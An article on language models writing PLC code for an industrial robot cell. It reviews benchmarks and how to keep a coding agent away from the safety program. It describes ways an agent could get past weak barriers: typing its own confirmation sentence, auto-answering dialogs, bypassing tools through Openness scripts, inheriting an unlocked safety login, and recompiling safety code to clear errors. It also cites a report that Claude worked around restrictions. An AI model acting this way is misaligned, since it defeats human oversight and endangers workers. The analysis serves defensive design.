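Retrieval helps because every vendor has its own dialect, and models have seen little code in each. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, built a coding assistant for Mitsubishi Electric controllers, whose manuals run to thousands of pages. In Mitsubishi's dialect, a P at the end of an instruction's name makes it run only when its condition changes from 0 to 1. The compiler accepts the instruction with or without the P, but if a part blocks a sensor for 0.5 s and the controller makes 100 passes a second, an instruction that adds 1 to a counter runs once with the P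 and 50 times without it.

The researchers gave each version of their assistant 100 requests and counted how many of the resulting programs compiled:

| Model | Without manuals | With manuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 87% |
| Small local model | 23% | 25% |
| Small local model trained on Mitsubishi code | 73% | 86% |

With the manuals, 50 of GPT-4.1's programs compiled at the first attempt and 23 more after one or two repairs. The trained local model nearly matched GPT-5. It needs only about 10 GB of memory and fits on a laptop, which helps companies that refuse to send their code to a cloud provider. But Kersting and colleagues didn't test what the programs did, and their users noticed that the small model often wrote incoherent logic that compiled anyway. Some of its programs contained pointless empty arrays.

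A model checker can give stronger evidence than a simulation because it doesn't depend on someone choosing the right inputs, but it often can't reach a result for programs with timers. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a model checker on programs from its own generation system, including 32 that contained an on-delay timer, the most common kind. For those 32 programs, the checker neither proved nor disproved any of the 174 rules. Robot cells use many timers, so an engineer would have to rely on simulation for much of their code.

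### Code that compiles but doesn't work

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated code compiles but is still wrong. The researchers collected 301 small programs and function blocks, mostly from public sources such as GitHub, and prepared a requirement for each. A model received the requirement and the list of inputs and outputs, but not the original program. The researchers then ran the original and generated programs with the same inputs and compared every output after every scan, counting any difference as a failure.

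One task asked for a shift register, which moves a row of bits along by one place and puts a new value at the front. On the robot cell's conveyor, such a row could record which of four positions hold a part. GPT-4o in effect wrote:

`Q0 := D0; Q1 := Q0; Q2 := Q1; Q3 := Q2;`

A PLC carries out these assignments in order. The first overwrites Q0, so the second copies the new value into Q1 instead of the old one, and the same error repeats in the remaining bits. If the bits are 1111 and the new value is 0, the result is 0000 instead of 0111, and the program loses its record of three parts. Reversing the order of the four assignments would fix this.

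In the test run, a reset two scans later set all the bits to 0 in both programs, so the final outputs agreed and a check of the last scan alone would have missed the error. Chen and colleagues examined 157 wrong programs from five models and found that such a check would have missed 98 of them. Checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. Some of these errors are harmless, such as a lamp that comes on one scan late, but a single wrong scan can start a robot whose cycle begins whenever a signal changes from 0 to 1.

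These are the results for the same five models when each had a single attempt:

| Model | Year | Compiles | Correct on every scan | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 84.4% | 72.8% | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 90.7% | 82.7% | 8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 89.0% | 78.1% | 11.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 89.0% | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 96.7% | 84.4% | 12.3 |

GPT-5.5's programs compiled and worked more often than GPT-4o's, by about 12 percentage points on each measure, so the gap between compiling and working hardly changed in two years. But the share of failures caught by the compiler fell from about 57% for GPT-4o to 21% for GPT-5.5. An engineer who upgrades to a newer model will get fewer bad programs, but a larger share of them will compile and then fail when run.

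Program length affects correctness at least as much as the choice of model. Averaged over all eight models in the study, 87% of programs were correct when the original had 20 lines or fewer, and 49% when it had more than 80. The most common mistakes were in how the program updated its outputs (43 of the 157), in arithmetic and limits (35), and in timing or the order of calls (25). Another 15 were in resets and priorities, the parts of the robot cell's standard program closest to its safety logic.

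The test strictly counts rounding differences as failures, but only three of the 157 fell into that group. It may overstate the models' ability, because most of the original programs were public and the models may have seen some of them in training.

### Whole machines in simulation

A program with correct outputs may still not make the machine do its job. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated machines. After each scan, the simulator moves the grippers, lifts and conveyors according to the program's outputs, and the new positions determine the sensor readings for the next scan. If the program closes a gripper too late, the part stays behind in the simulation, and the program has to continue from there.

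The researchers based the 100 tasks on control patterns in industrial projects. Each task runs under several conditions, such as a faster or slower gripper, for a total of 473 cases. Each model wrote three programs per task without seeing test results, for a total of 1,419 cases per model. The simulator also checks for breaches of safety constraints, such as two conflicting commands or a movement without its interlock (a condition that must hold before an action may start).

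| Model | Programs accepted for simulation, by case | Task completed, all cases | Constraint broken, simulated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 49% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 53% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 61% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 63% | 17% |

Newer models write PLC code much better than older ones. Most programs from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o failed a preliminary check of their format and their inputs and outputs, but that explains only part of the difference between it and the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. Among the cases that ran, GPT-4o completed 14% and GPT-5.5 completed 64%. Newer models have appeared since, so a plant could probably get better results today.

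The tasks have three levels of difficulty. An easy task involves a single function, such as gripping a part. A medium task links several functions of one job, such as gripping, lifting and placing. In a hard task, independent jobs compete for the same equipment, for example when two conveyors share one robot. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases, 84% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. The hard tasks also have far more inputs and outputs, so shared equipment may not be the only reason they are hard.

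Generated code can complete its task and still break a constraint. GPT-5.5 did this in 16 cases, which an engineer who checked only whether the parts ended up in the right place would have accepted. In another 289 cases, it failed the task without breaking any constraint. Kim and colleagues had four practitioners review the tasks but haven't compared the simulated machines with measurements from real ones, so the percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting what would happen in a factory.

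### A lift that starts too early

The researchers use a gripper and a lift to illustrate how a program can give the right commands in the right order and still fail. The generated program closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. In simplified form:

`Wait(IN := CloseGripper, PT := T#150ms);`

`Lift := Wait.Q;`

The first line starts a timer when the program commands the gripper to close. After 150 ms the timer's output, `Wait.Q`, becomes 1, and the second line starts the lift. The 150 ms delay is only an example, but the other details are realistic and come from one of the benchmark's gripper tasks. In that task, the controller scans every 10 ms, the gripper takes between 100 and 200 ms to close, and a sensor detects when the gripper holds the part.

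| Time after the command | Gripper that needs 120 ms | Gripper that needs 180 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Fingers start to close | Fingers start to close |
| 120 ms | Gripper holds the part | Fingers are still closing |
| 150 ms | Lift rises with the part | Lift rises without the part |
| 180 ms | Part is on its way up | Fingers close too late |

Both grippers work within their specification. An engineer who tests the program on the faster one will see nothing wrong, and the fault will appear months later on another machine, or on the same machine on a cold morning when the air cylinder moves slowly.

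The program compiles. It would also satisfy a rule such as "the lift never starts before the command to close the gripper", so a model checker with that rule would pass it. The mistake is that the program treats its own command as proof that the gripper has done something. A better version uses the sensor:

`Lift := CloseGripper AND PartHeld;`

Now the lift waits 120 ms for one gripper and 180 ms for the other, and it never starts if there is no part. The program can still use the timer to raise an alarm if `PartHeld` hasn't arrived after, say, 500 ms.

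Lengthening the wait to 250 ms would cover the whole permitted range, so the code would probably pass a simulation that stays within that range. But the fault would return if a worn gripper took 300 ms, and no wait would help if the conveyor had not delivered a part. On a real machine, the fingers might also catch the part by its top edge and drop it halfway through the swing, which no safety function in the robot cell would prevent.

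### When the model tests its own code

Several systems try to catch such mistakes by having the model test and repair its program. Tu and colleagues at the appliance maker Midea and its robot subsidiary KUKA developed SemaPLC, which reviews the code against the requirement, compiles it, and then runs it with forced inputs. Any edit cancels all earlier test results, so the system can't deliver a program based on tests of an older version.

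The team tried the system on 65 sections of industrial plants with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding one kind of check at a time. The score is the average share of output signals that matched a reference program:

| Checks | Score out of 100 | Text processed per task, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 34,000 |
| Review against the requirement | 30 | 60,000 |
| Review and compiler | 44 | 74,000 |
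| Review, compiler and test runs | 54 | 129,000 |

In one refinery section, the program had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. The first version compiled but used 2,500 for both. When the system forced a low flow and the output was 2,500, the model found the mistake and corrected it. KUKA estimates in its project reports that PLC development time fell by 45% on average, but this figure doesn't come from a controlled comparison.

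Other researchers have had less success with SemaPLC. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it around GPT-4o, with a cap on calls and cost, and it got 46% of their 301 tasks right, against 73% for a single attempt by GPT-4o alone. Kim and colleagues tested SemaPLC and three other systems with GPT-5.5. SemaPLC completed 55% of cases, GPT-5.5 alone completed 61%, and none of the four systems was clearly better than the model alone. Both teams had to adapt the software to their own tasks, which may have hurt its results. Tu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each found that their own system performed best. The system built by Chen and colleagues writes five versions of each program and picks one, and it got 83% correct, against 75% for a single attempt, averaged over eight models. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and their result deserves the most weight because they had no system of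 their own to test.

Self-testing can miss errors because a language model may misread a requirement the same way in both the program and its checks. In one gripper task, the program had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor reported when the receiver had the part. The language model misinterpreted the sensor's signal as meaning that the receiver was ready. It wrote a program that waited for the signal before releasing the part, then wrote rules for the model checker that required this wait. The program passed the check, but in the simulation the gripper held the part for all 1,600 scans because the signal could only come after the release.

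The tests are also often wrong. In a pilot with 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 138 sets of model-written tests on the original, correct programs, which passed only 75 of the sets. A system that required code to pass every test would have rejected correct code in nearly half of these trials, or introduced errors to make it pass.

### Graphical languages

Nearly all of these results are for Structured Text, but the safety programs of Siemens and Rockwell controllers must be in graphical languages. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the automation company ABB, provides the best evidence on Function Block Diagram. In the study, GPT-5 turned written descriptions of ten industrial plants, in 65 sections, into diagrams.

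The model writes a list of blocks, their settings and the connections between them, and an ordinary program positions the blocks and lines in the diagram. The robot cell's power rule would need one AND block with two inputs, `DoorClosed` and `StopReleased`, and an output to `Power`. Because the blocks come from a tested library, the model can make fewer kinds of mistakes than when it writes free text.

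GPT-5 chose the right control strategy in every section, made 98.6% of the connections that the strategy required, and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. The researchers compared the diagrams with a reference but didn't run them. They also left out the "glue logic", the ANDs, ORs and timers between the main blocks, because there are many correct ways to arrange it. In a safety program, the main danger is in this logic, because one OR in place of an AND can make the guard door useless.

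The study's estimate that the tool saves 94 to 96% of the work needs a similar correction. It leaves out the time an engineer needs to check the logic, a median of 43 minutes per section, on the grounds that a hand-drawn diagram needs the same check. Including the check for both methods lowers the saving to between 63 and 72%. That is still a lot, but most of the remaining work is review, and reviewers who see good diagrams all day may stop reading closely.

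Tu and colleagues adapted the same 65 plant sections for Structured Text and ran the resulting programs. With GPT-5.5, their system scored 65 out of 100 for matching outputs. This score and the 98.6 for diagrams don't show that models are better at diagrams, because the 98.6 counts correct connections on paper, while the 65 counts correct signals in a running program and includes a zero for any program that won't start. No one in these studies gave the same model the same tasks in both kinds of language and ran the results.

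*LLM4SFC* (Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar technique for Sequential Function Chart, used at the engineering company Bosch. The model writes a shortened description of the steps and transitions, and software blocks any next piece of text that would break the format. Between 75 and 94% of attempts produced a valid chart, depending on the model and method. A chart counts as valid if the engineering tool can open it, so a valid chart can still have its steps in the wrong order, such as a robot lifting before it grips.

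None of these benchmarks includes Ladder, the only language that GuardLogix accepts for its safety task. The closest work, by Zhang and de Sousa and cited by Koziolek and colleagues, is on having models draw ladder diagrams with text characters. Simple Ladder ought to be easy for a current model, since a rung is a Boolean expression, but a plant that wants to know how often a model gets it right will have to run its own tests.

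### Safety constraints and safety functions

Of the five main studies, the number that describe a task with a certified safety function or a block of a safety program is zero. Several include something that sounds similar:

| Study | Safety-related content | Safety functions or safety-program blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reset and priority logic | None described |
| Kim and colleagues | Safety constraints, such as interlocks | None described |
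| Koziolek and colleagues | Interlocks and alarms | None described |
| Tu and colleagues | Interlocks and fault responses, but alarm and fault outputs don't count towards the score | None described |
| Kersting and colleagues | None | None described |

A safety constraint in a benchmark is a scoring rule. For example, one of PLCWorld's gripper tasks forbids the program to start the operation before the start signal. If the program does so, the simulator records a violation and continues. A safety function, by contrast, has to prevent the harm even when the standard program is wrong. Kim and colleagues state that their safety measure is not a certification. It also cannot be converted into a SIL, because it counts test cases in which the program misbehaved, whereas a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour.

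The word "safe" causes more confusion in the Bosch study, which uses "Safe SFC" for a chart whose parallel branches can't get out of step. In a chart without this property, a jump out of the branch that moves the robot could leave the branch that moves the conveyor running on its own. A chart can have this property without performing a safety function such as monitoring the guard door.

*Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) comes a little closer to testing safety logic. The researchers had Claude reconstruct lost programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Thirty of the programs were interlocks that came with 275 written rules, 201 of them about safety. The reconstructed programs at first satisfied 250 of the 275 rules. This rose to 271 after the researchers added recordings of deliberately triggered rare events, such as a reset after a fault. The original programs satisfied 273. Testing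 generated code only by watching normal production may therefore miss violations, because a normal shift may never include someone opening the door with a part in the gripper. However, these interlocks are also ordinary code, and the study does not assign them a SIL.

In ABB's study, the block library that the researchers built for their tests made some protective features awkward to implement, such as allowing acid to flow only while the reactor's level is within a permitted range. GPT-5 sometimes invented its own logic for these features and sometimes left them out. An engineer can find invented logic by reading the diagram, but has to check the written requirement to notice that a feature is missing.

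A real safety program would help more against some kinds of violation in PLCWorld than others. GPT-5.5 failed the task or broke a constraint in 520 of the simulated cases. In about 30% of these, its program gave conflicting commands or ignored an interlock, and in about 24% it broke a rule about holding, supporting or making room for a part. In about 8%, something moved where it shouldn't have. A case can fall into more than one group. In the robot cell, zones in the robot's safety configuration could stop some of the wrong movements, but they wouldn't keep the gripper from dropping a part.

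## Can a generator be confined to the standard program?

In those tests, the models' only task was to write production code. In a factory, one project usually holds both the conveyor code and the guard-door code, and an agent that can open the project may be able to access both. Confinement means nothing the generator does can put a changed safety program or changed safety settings into the controller unless an authorised person acts.

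Confinement depends on every route from the model to the controller. A change such as a longer door delay has to pass every barrier on its route, so one barrier that always holds is enough to block that route. But an agent may be able to edit a block, import a file or restore a backup, and each of these routes needs such a barrier.

In most cells, an agent can be kept from changing the safety program, at least by mistake, if it works under an account without safety rights and only people know the controller password. Instructions and typed confirmations are easier to set up but much weaker.

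| Place | What enforces it | Who can lift it | Does an honest mistake get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Only the model's compliance | Anyone whose text reaches the model | Yes |
| Tools the model receives | The connector's code | Whoever configures the connector | Yes, if a tool accepts any block |
| Engineering tool's programming interface | The engineering tool and Windows | The computer's administrator | Depends on the product and version |
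| Project password | The engineering tool | Anyone who knows it | Only after someone has logged in |
| Controller password or key | The controller | Anyone who knows the password, or a person at the cabinet | Only after someone has unlocked it |
| Separate controllers | Wiring and network | Someone who connects them | Only through a shared project or network |

### Instructions and tools

The easiest barrier to set up is a line in the prompt such as "never change the safety program". It depends entirely on the model's tendency to follow instructions, and other text the model reads, such as a comment in an old block, can weaken it.

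An ordinary request can also conflict with an instruction to stay out of the safety program. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to show a part counter on the operator screen and clear any compile errors. The agent adds `PartCount` to `DataToSafety`, which makes the safety program inconsistent. The quickest way to clear the resulting error is to recompile the safety program, which the other instruction forbids. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

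A plant can limit the agent's tools instead. An agent usually reaches TIA Portal through a connector, a program that offers the model a list of actions. TiaCommander, a free beta by a group of automation engineers, has 19 tools with 230 actions, which include creating blocks in Structured Text, Ladder and Function Block Diagram, changing network settings, compiling, and downloading to the controller. None of the tools is specifically for safety code, and one action's description begins "Delete any block". If an agent has that action for its conveyor work, TIA Portal's own protection has to stop it from deleting the guard-door block. A stricter connector would check each block first and refuse the call if the block belongs to the safety program.

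Even a strict connector can't confine an agent that can write and run its own programs. TiaCommander's list of tested assistants includes Claude Code and Codex CLI, both of which can run commands on the engineer's computer. SkillsMP's *tia-csharp-common*, a set of reference notes for Claude Code, explains how to write C# programs that control TIA Portal directly. An agent with these notes and a command line doesn't need the tool that the plant removed. The notes require a preview or the user's confirmation before the model deletes anything, but this is again an instruction rather than a technical restriction.

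### A confirmation that the model types itself

TiaCommander's download action requires a `confirm` parameter containing the sentence "I understand this will modify the PLC". The model reads this sentence in the action's description and fills it in the same way it fills in the controller's name, so the parameter doesn't show that a human approved the download. By default, the action then starts the controller.

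Having to write out the consequence may make a model less likely to download by accident, but the sentence is not evidence that a person agreed. A confirmation can only show that if the agent is unable to complete it without a person, and the agent can complete this one alone. The action that sets up the connection for a download even has an option called `skipConfirm`.

TiaCommander's deletion check is better designed than its download check, which uses the same sentence every time. To delete a statement from a program, the model has to give the statement's position and text, and the connector compares that text with what is really at that position. If an earlier edit has shifted the lines, the comparison fails and the connector deletes nothing. A person still isn't involved, but the model can fail this check if it is wrong about what the project contains.

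Dialogs in the engineering tool have the same weakness as the typed sentence, because a connected program can answer them when TIA Portal needs a decision. The sample code in SkillsMP's notes answers "Yes" to every question, which the notes describe as the most common pattern in automation. Siemens' manual *TIA Portal Openness* (2019) already had a section on acknowledging dialogs from a program.

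Some assistants can pause before a risky action and wait for the engineer to approve it. This is a human check if the agent can't switch it off, but its value depends on how carefully the engineer reviews the action. Suppose an agent makes 2,500 changes a year, mistakenly alters safety code in 1 of 100, and the engineer overlooks 1 in 10 of those. Two or three safety changes a year would then go unnoticed. The engineer would miss more if they relied on the agent's summary of each change, because a model that misinterpreted the task may also describe the result wrongly.

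### From chat to deployment in four steps

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an agent that leaves the risky steps to a person. They work at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany and built it on their earlier coding assistant for Mitsubishi controllers. It has four levels of access:

1. Advice: the agent only answers questions.
2. Code: the agent shows a program in the chat when the engineer asks for one.
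3. Compilation: the engineer starts the compiler, and the agent receives the error messages.
4. Deployment: the engineer confirms the download to the PLC.

The web application has manual controls for compiling and deploying, and its design leaves every tool action to the engineer. A sentence in the model's output therefore shouldn't be able to start a download, whereas the sentence that TiaCommander requires can.

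The demonstration plant sorts metal discs by colour. Before the engineer asks for any code, the agent can look up the plant's signal list, variable names, module layout and existing programs. When the engineer asked for blue discs, the agent answered that the plant had only chrome, red and black ones. It then wrote a program for a sequence of five discs. The engineer compiled it, asked a follow-up question, compiled again and downloaded the result, and chose to clear the controller's stored values before starting it. In the robot cell, clearing stored values could erase the program's record of which conveyor positions hold parts, so it makes sense for a person to decide.

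Kersting and Benndorf also had to describe the machine to the model in words, for example where the magazines are and what their sensors detect, because the signal list didn't contain this. The robot cell would need the same kind of description, because the signal name `ResetButton` doesn't indicate that pressing the button means the cell is empty.

The four levels control when code moves towards the machine but not which program it changes, and the paper doesn't mention safety programs. An engineer at the fourth level who has seen "compilation successful" has no reason to look at the guard-door logic. The evidence is also thin so far, because the researchers have shown the agent on one plant and haven't yet done the quantitative evaluation they plan.

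### What TIA Portal Openness can reach

Openness is Siemens' interface for programs that control TIA Portal. TiaCommander uses it, as does *TIA-Portal MCP-Server*, a connector for GitHub Copilot. The connector's setup instructions require the user to belong to a Windows group called "Siemens TIA Openness", so an administrator can keep agents out by leaving their accounts out of the group. But membership gives access to the whole interface. If a plant adds an agent's account so that the agent can write conveyor code, it needs another way to protect the safety program.

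Siemens' public notes on this are short. Siemens' *Readme TIA Portal Openness* (2025) states that restrictions apply to fail-safe functions and refers readers to the safety manual without listing any. The release note for the next version of the safety software, which Devicebase's *Sales and delivery release STEP 7 Safety Basic / Advanced V21* reproduces, lists three new functions for Openness programs:

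- They can read the safety signatures stored in a project.
- They can set the parameters of many fail-safe input and output modules at once.
- They can switch a controller's fail-safe capability on or off.

Reading signatures is useful for checking an agent's work. The other two functions change safety settings, and the release note doesn't state which login they need. SkillsMP's notes also mention a separate code library, `Siemens.Engineering.Safety`, but describe its contents only as "safety operations". None of these three documents settles whether a program can log in to the safety program with a password. A plant should assume that it can, and should never give an agent the password. It should also check again after every upgrade, since version 21 gave programs more access to safety settings.

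An agent could plausibly end up switching off a controller's fail-safe capability while using SIMATIC AX, a newer Siemens environment in which engineers write PLC code as text. According to the documentation quoted in a forum question, *TIAX library development workflow and safety*, the AX tools have no fail-safe functions for any hardware, and anyone who wants to use them with a fail-safe PLC should disable "F-activation", with an exception for making libraries. (The question dates from the time of TIA Portal V18 or later, so the rule may have changed.) This is a good barrier, because whatever a generator writes in AX should be standard code only, including a library that an engineer later uses in TIA Portal. But an agent that has to get AX code running on the robot cell's controller could take the rule as an instruction for fixing its problem, and Openness now has a function that disables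 F-activation. The fail-safe output modules would then stop receiving valid messages and should stay off. The plant would lose production, and the controller would be left without its safety program.

Generated code can also enter a project without Openness. On Siemens' support forum, Pegaia (2024) recommends a text format for PLC blocks as ideal for code from external generators. According to the same thread, TIA Portal V21 can import this format through its version control interface. An agent can therefore still get code into the project if a plant blocks Openness but imports every file the agent leaves in a shared folder.

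Phoenix Contact's documentation is clearer. PLCnext Engineer imports safety data only if the user has logged on to the safety-related area, so an unauthorised import fails. However, the import deletes all existing safety program units before bringing in the new ones, so a mistaken import during a logged-on session could replace the robot cell's whole safety program.

### What the commercial agents allow

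Siemens says its agent for TIA Portal, the Eigen Engineering Agent, writes Structured Text and Ladder, corrects compile errors, changes the properties of many objects at once and configures hardware. Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) gives Siemens's own figures from a pilot with over 100 companies in 19 countries, in which tasks took between a fifth and half of the usual time.

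Neither the product page nor the announcement mentions safety programs. Eigen may well block changes to them, but a buyer has to ask, because three of its advertised functions could involve them. Ladder is one of the two languages of Siemens safety programs, so the language does not keep Eigen out of them. Correcting compile errors can lead to changes in the safety program, as it did with the part counter. "Hardware" can include the settings of a fail-safe module, such as how long the controller waits for an overdue message.

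T-IA Connect is a third-party product that costs from €10 a day and is advertised as having more than 393 tools for TIA Portal V17 to V21. In its demonstration, a program requests a block for a water pump and compiles it, and according to the vendor no TIA Portal window opens. This is convenient for testing hundreds of blocks overnight, but an engineer can't notice a wrong edit by watching the screen, so any check has to happen afterwards, on the finished project.

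### An agent in an unlocked session

An engineer enters the project password to correct the guard door delay and the controller password to load the change. Forty minutes later, the test is finished but the project is still open, and the engineer asks an agent to write the part counter. Because both passwords have already been entered, neither protects the guard door any longer. If the agent recompiles the safety program to clear an error, TIA Portal may attribute the step to the engineer and record it under the engineer's name in the change history.

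Attaching a connector to a copy of TIA Portal that is already running is a normal way to use it. TiaCommander's `connect` action does this and loads the first project in that copy. Siemens' readme and release note do not specify whether an attached program inherits the safety login. A plant can find out in a few minutes by opening a test project, logging in, attaching the agent, and asking it to change a comment in a safety block. Until someone has run this test on the installed version, it is prudent to assume that the agent inherits the login.

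Disconnecting the agent doesn't end the login either. Siemens' *Configuring Fail-Safe Controllers* lists three ways to end it: log out in the safety administration editor, delete the access rights from the Online menu, or close TIA Portal. By default, TiaCommander leaves TIA Portal running when it disconnects, so the login would still be active for the next agent.

Phoenix Contact's automatic logoff would help with a forgotten session, but some plants may not have it yet. A 2025 edition of the PLCnext Engineer help page says the logoff "will be implemented soon".

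Giving the agent a separate account is safer than relying on engineers to log out, which they will sometimes forget to do. Devicebase's *Sales and delivery release STEP 7 Safety Basic / Advanced V20* reports that Siemens' central user management now takes permissions for fail-safe functions into account. A plant can therefore create a user for the agent that can edit only standard blocks. The agent also needs its own Windows account. According to SkillsMP's notes, a program can open a protected project as the current Windows user without a password prompt, so an agent running on the engineer's desktop could sign in as the engineer.

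### The controller, its key and a second controller

The controller's password or lock applies to a download whichever software sends it, so the limits of the engineering tool's programming interface matter much less. An unintended download succeeds only if someone has unlocked the controller or stored the password where the agent can use it.

TiaCommander can store controller passwords. It protects them against theft by encrypting them, tying them to one computer and never displaying them. But the agent can use a stored password without seeing it, because the connector supplies it automatically when the agent connects to read live values. The documentation describes this for live data, not for downloads. An engineer should still store only a password that permits reading, and never the one for safety changes.

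Someone has to be at the cabinet to turn a key switch, so it passes the empty-building test. The protection fails if the key is left in the wrong position, as happened at the plant in Saudi Arabia.

With two separate controllers, the agent's computer can have a network connection to the standard PLC and none to the safety PLC. Even an agent that knew every password couldn't load a new door delay. The engineering computers have to be separated too. If both programs are in one project, as in PLCnext Engineer, an agent could change the safety part, and an engineer could later download the change without noticing. A second controller is most needed where an agent has to download code with nobody present.

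### A minimal arrangement for the robot cell

The robot cell has one Siemens safety PLC, and a person can be present for every download. The following arrangement needs no extra controller:

1. The agent works on a copy of the project, on its own virtual machine and under its own account. The account has no safety rights, and the machine has no network connection to the controller.
2. The agent's tools let it read the project, write standard blocks, compile and simulate. They refuse to write `DataToSafety` or the routine that copies values for the safety program.
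3. When the agent has finished, a release script makes a copy of the project that nobody can change afterwards. The agent can't edit the script.
4. The script compiles the copy without a safety login. If the safety program needs recompiling, the script rejects the update.
5. The script compares the safety signatures and lists every new or changed line that writes to a signal the safety program reads.
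6. An engineer reads the list and downloads that same copy. If TIA Portal asks for a safety password at any point, the engineer stops.

The fourth step catches changes to the data interface, such as `PartCount`, and the list in the fifth step catches lines that set a permitted signal, such as a reset. The signature alone would not reveal either of these.

The comparison needs the signatures from the acceptance record, the new project and the controller. Since version 21, Openness can supply the project's signature. The release note mentions only offline signatures, so the engineer may have to read the controller's signature in TIA Portal. The acceptance record has to be stored where the agent has no write access.

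| New project | Controller | Likely reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted value | Accepted value | Only standard code has changed | Download |
| Different | Accepted value | The update contains a safety change | Reject the update |
| Accepted value | Different | Someone changed the controller after acceptance | Stop the cell and investigate |
| Different | Same value as the project | Someone loaded a safety change that has no acceptance record | Stop the cell and investigate |

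A script that compared only the project with the controller would approve the last case, because the two values match. That case is also the most likely result of the unlocked session, in which an agent changes the safety program and downloads it straight away.

The comparison checks for mistakes and wouldn't reliably stop someone from forging a match. To protect against forgery, the cell relies on the lack of safety rights and of a network connection.

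A locked GuardLogix controller makes much of this comparison itself, but before the download, a script can still show the engineer more precisely what changed. According to Rockwell Automation, the tags that carry standard values into the safety program have their own aggregate signature, which is 64 zeros if there are no such tags. If an agent's update changes the signature from zeros to any other value, the project has its first connection from standard code into the safety program, and the engineer can find it among those tags.

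## What happens when a generator writes the safety program

Under that arrangement, engineers still write the emergency-stop and guard-door logic by hand. Some plants will want a generator to write it too. An authorised engineer will then load the generated program on purpose, so passwords and signatures won't stop the generator's mistakes, such as a wrong line in the emergency-stop logic, from reaching the machine.

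### An emergency stop that restarts the conveyor

A worker catches a sleeve where the conveyor enters the robot cell. A colleague hits the emergency stop, and the conveyor stops. The button stays in until someone twists it to release it. In a correct safety program, releasing the button doesn't bring the power back. Someone first has to check that nobody is in danger and then press the separate reset button:

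`StopOK := StopReleased AND (StopOK OR ResetPressed);`

The contactors can close only if `StopOK` is 1. The guard door has its own similar value. `ResetPressed` is 1 for one scan when someone presses reset. Because `StopOK` also appears on the right side of the line, once it is 0 it stays 0 until a reset. On a Siemens or Rockwell controller, an engineer would draw this as a diagram, but the logic is the same.

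An engineer asks a generator for emergency-stop logic that "makes the cell ready again when the operator releases the button". The generator takes "ready" to mean that the power returns, and in effect writes:

`StopOK := StopReleased;`

| Scan | Event | `StopReleased` | `ResetPressed` | Correct `StopOK` | Generated `StopOK` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conveyor running | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Colleague hits the button | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
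| 3 | Button still in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Colleague releases the button | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 5 | Nobody has pressed reset | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 6 | Colleague presses reset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Conveyor running | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only between the release and the reset. In a real stop, that period is much longer than two scans. If it lasts a minute and the safety program runs every 30 ms, the generated output is wrong for 2,000 scans.

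Whether the conveyor moves also depends on the standard program. If the program's run command stayed at 1 during the stop, as it would after the "simplification" of the conveyor line described earlier, the belt starts when the colleague twists the button, while the sleeve may still be caught.

### From the compiler to the acceptance test

The compiler accepts the generated line because it copies one safety value to another of the same type. Coded processing detects no error either, because the controller executes the faulty logic correctly. The line uses no data from the standard program, so the checks at the data interface don't apply. It also runs slightly faster than the correct version, so no watchdog trips.

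The engineer knows both passwords, so the download succeeds, and the engineer records the new signature. If the acceptance test misses the mistake, that signature identifies the faulty program as the accepted one. Anyone who corrects the line has to repeat the acceptance.

A reviewer could find the missing reset, but an omission is easy to overlook. An automatic reset also isn't always a mistake. Under IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one, a rule reproduced in ABB's *SF_EmergencyStop*. PLCopen's *Safety Software Technical Specification Part 1* (2023), from an association of automation companies, therefore allows an automatic reset if other measures reliably prevent the restart. To judge the line, the reviewer has to know whether this cell has such measures.

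Comments can mislead the reviewer. A generator may well put "manual reset required after emergency stop" above code that doesn't require a reset. According to Siemens, comments don't affect the signature of a safety block, and engineers can edit them even after acceptance. A reviewer should read the logic before the comments.

The obvious tests also miss the fault. The conveyor stops when the button is pressed, and it runs again after the button is released and reset is pressed, just as in the correct version. To find the fault, the tester has to release the button without pressing reset and watch the contactors. Watching only the belt isn't enough, because if the standard program waits for a new start command, the contactors close but the belt stays still. A later change to the standard program could make the belt move too.

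### Certified blocks

Engineers rarely need to write the reset logic themselves. PLCopen specifies 22 standard blocks for common safety functions, including emergency stops, guard doors, mode switches and light curtains. Vendors build their own versions and have them certified. CODESYS, which makes PLC programming software, says certified blocks reduce the time and cost of development, verification and acceptance. Siemens offers an emergency-stop block called ESTOP1 and a TÜV-checked library of basic safety functions.

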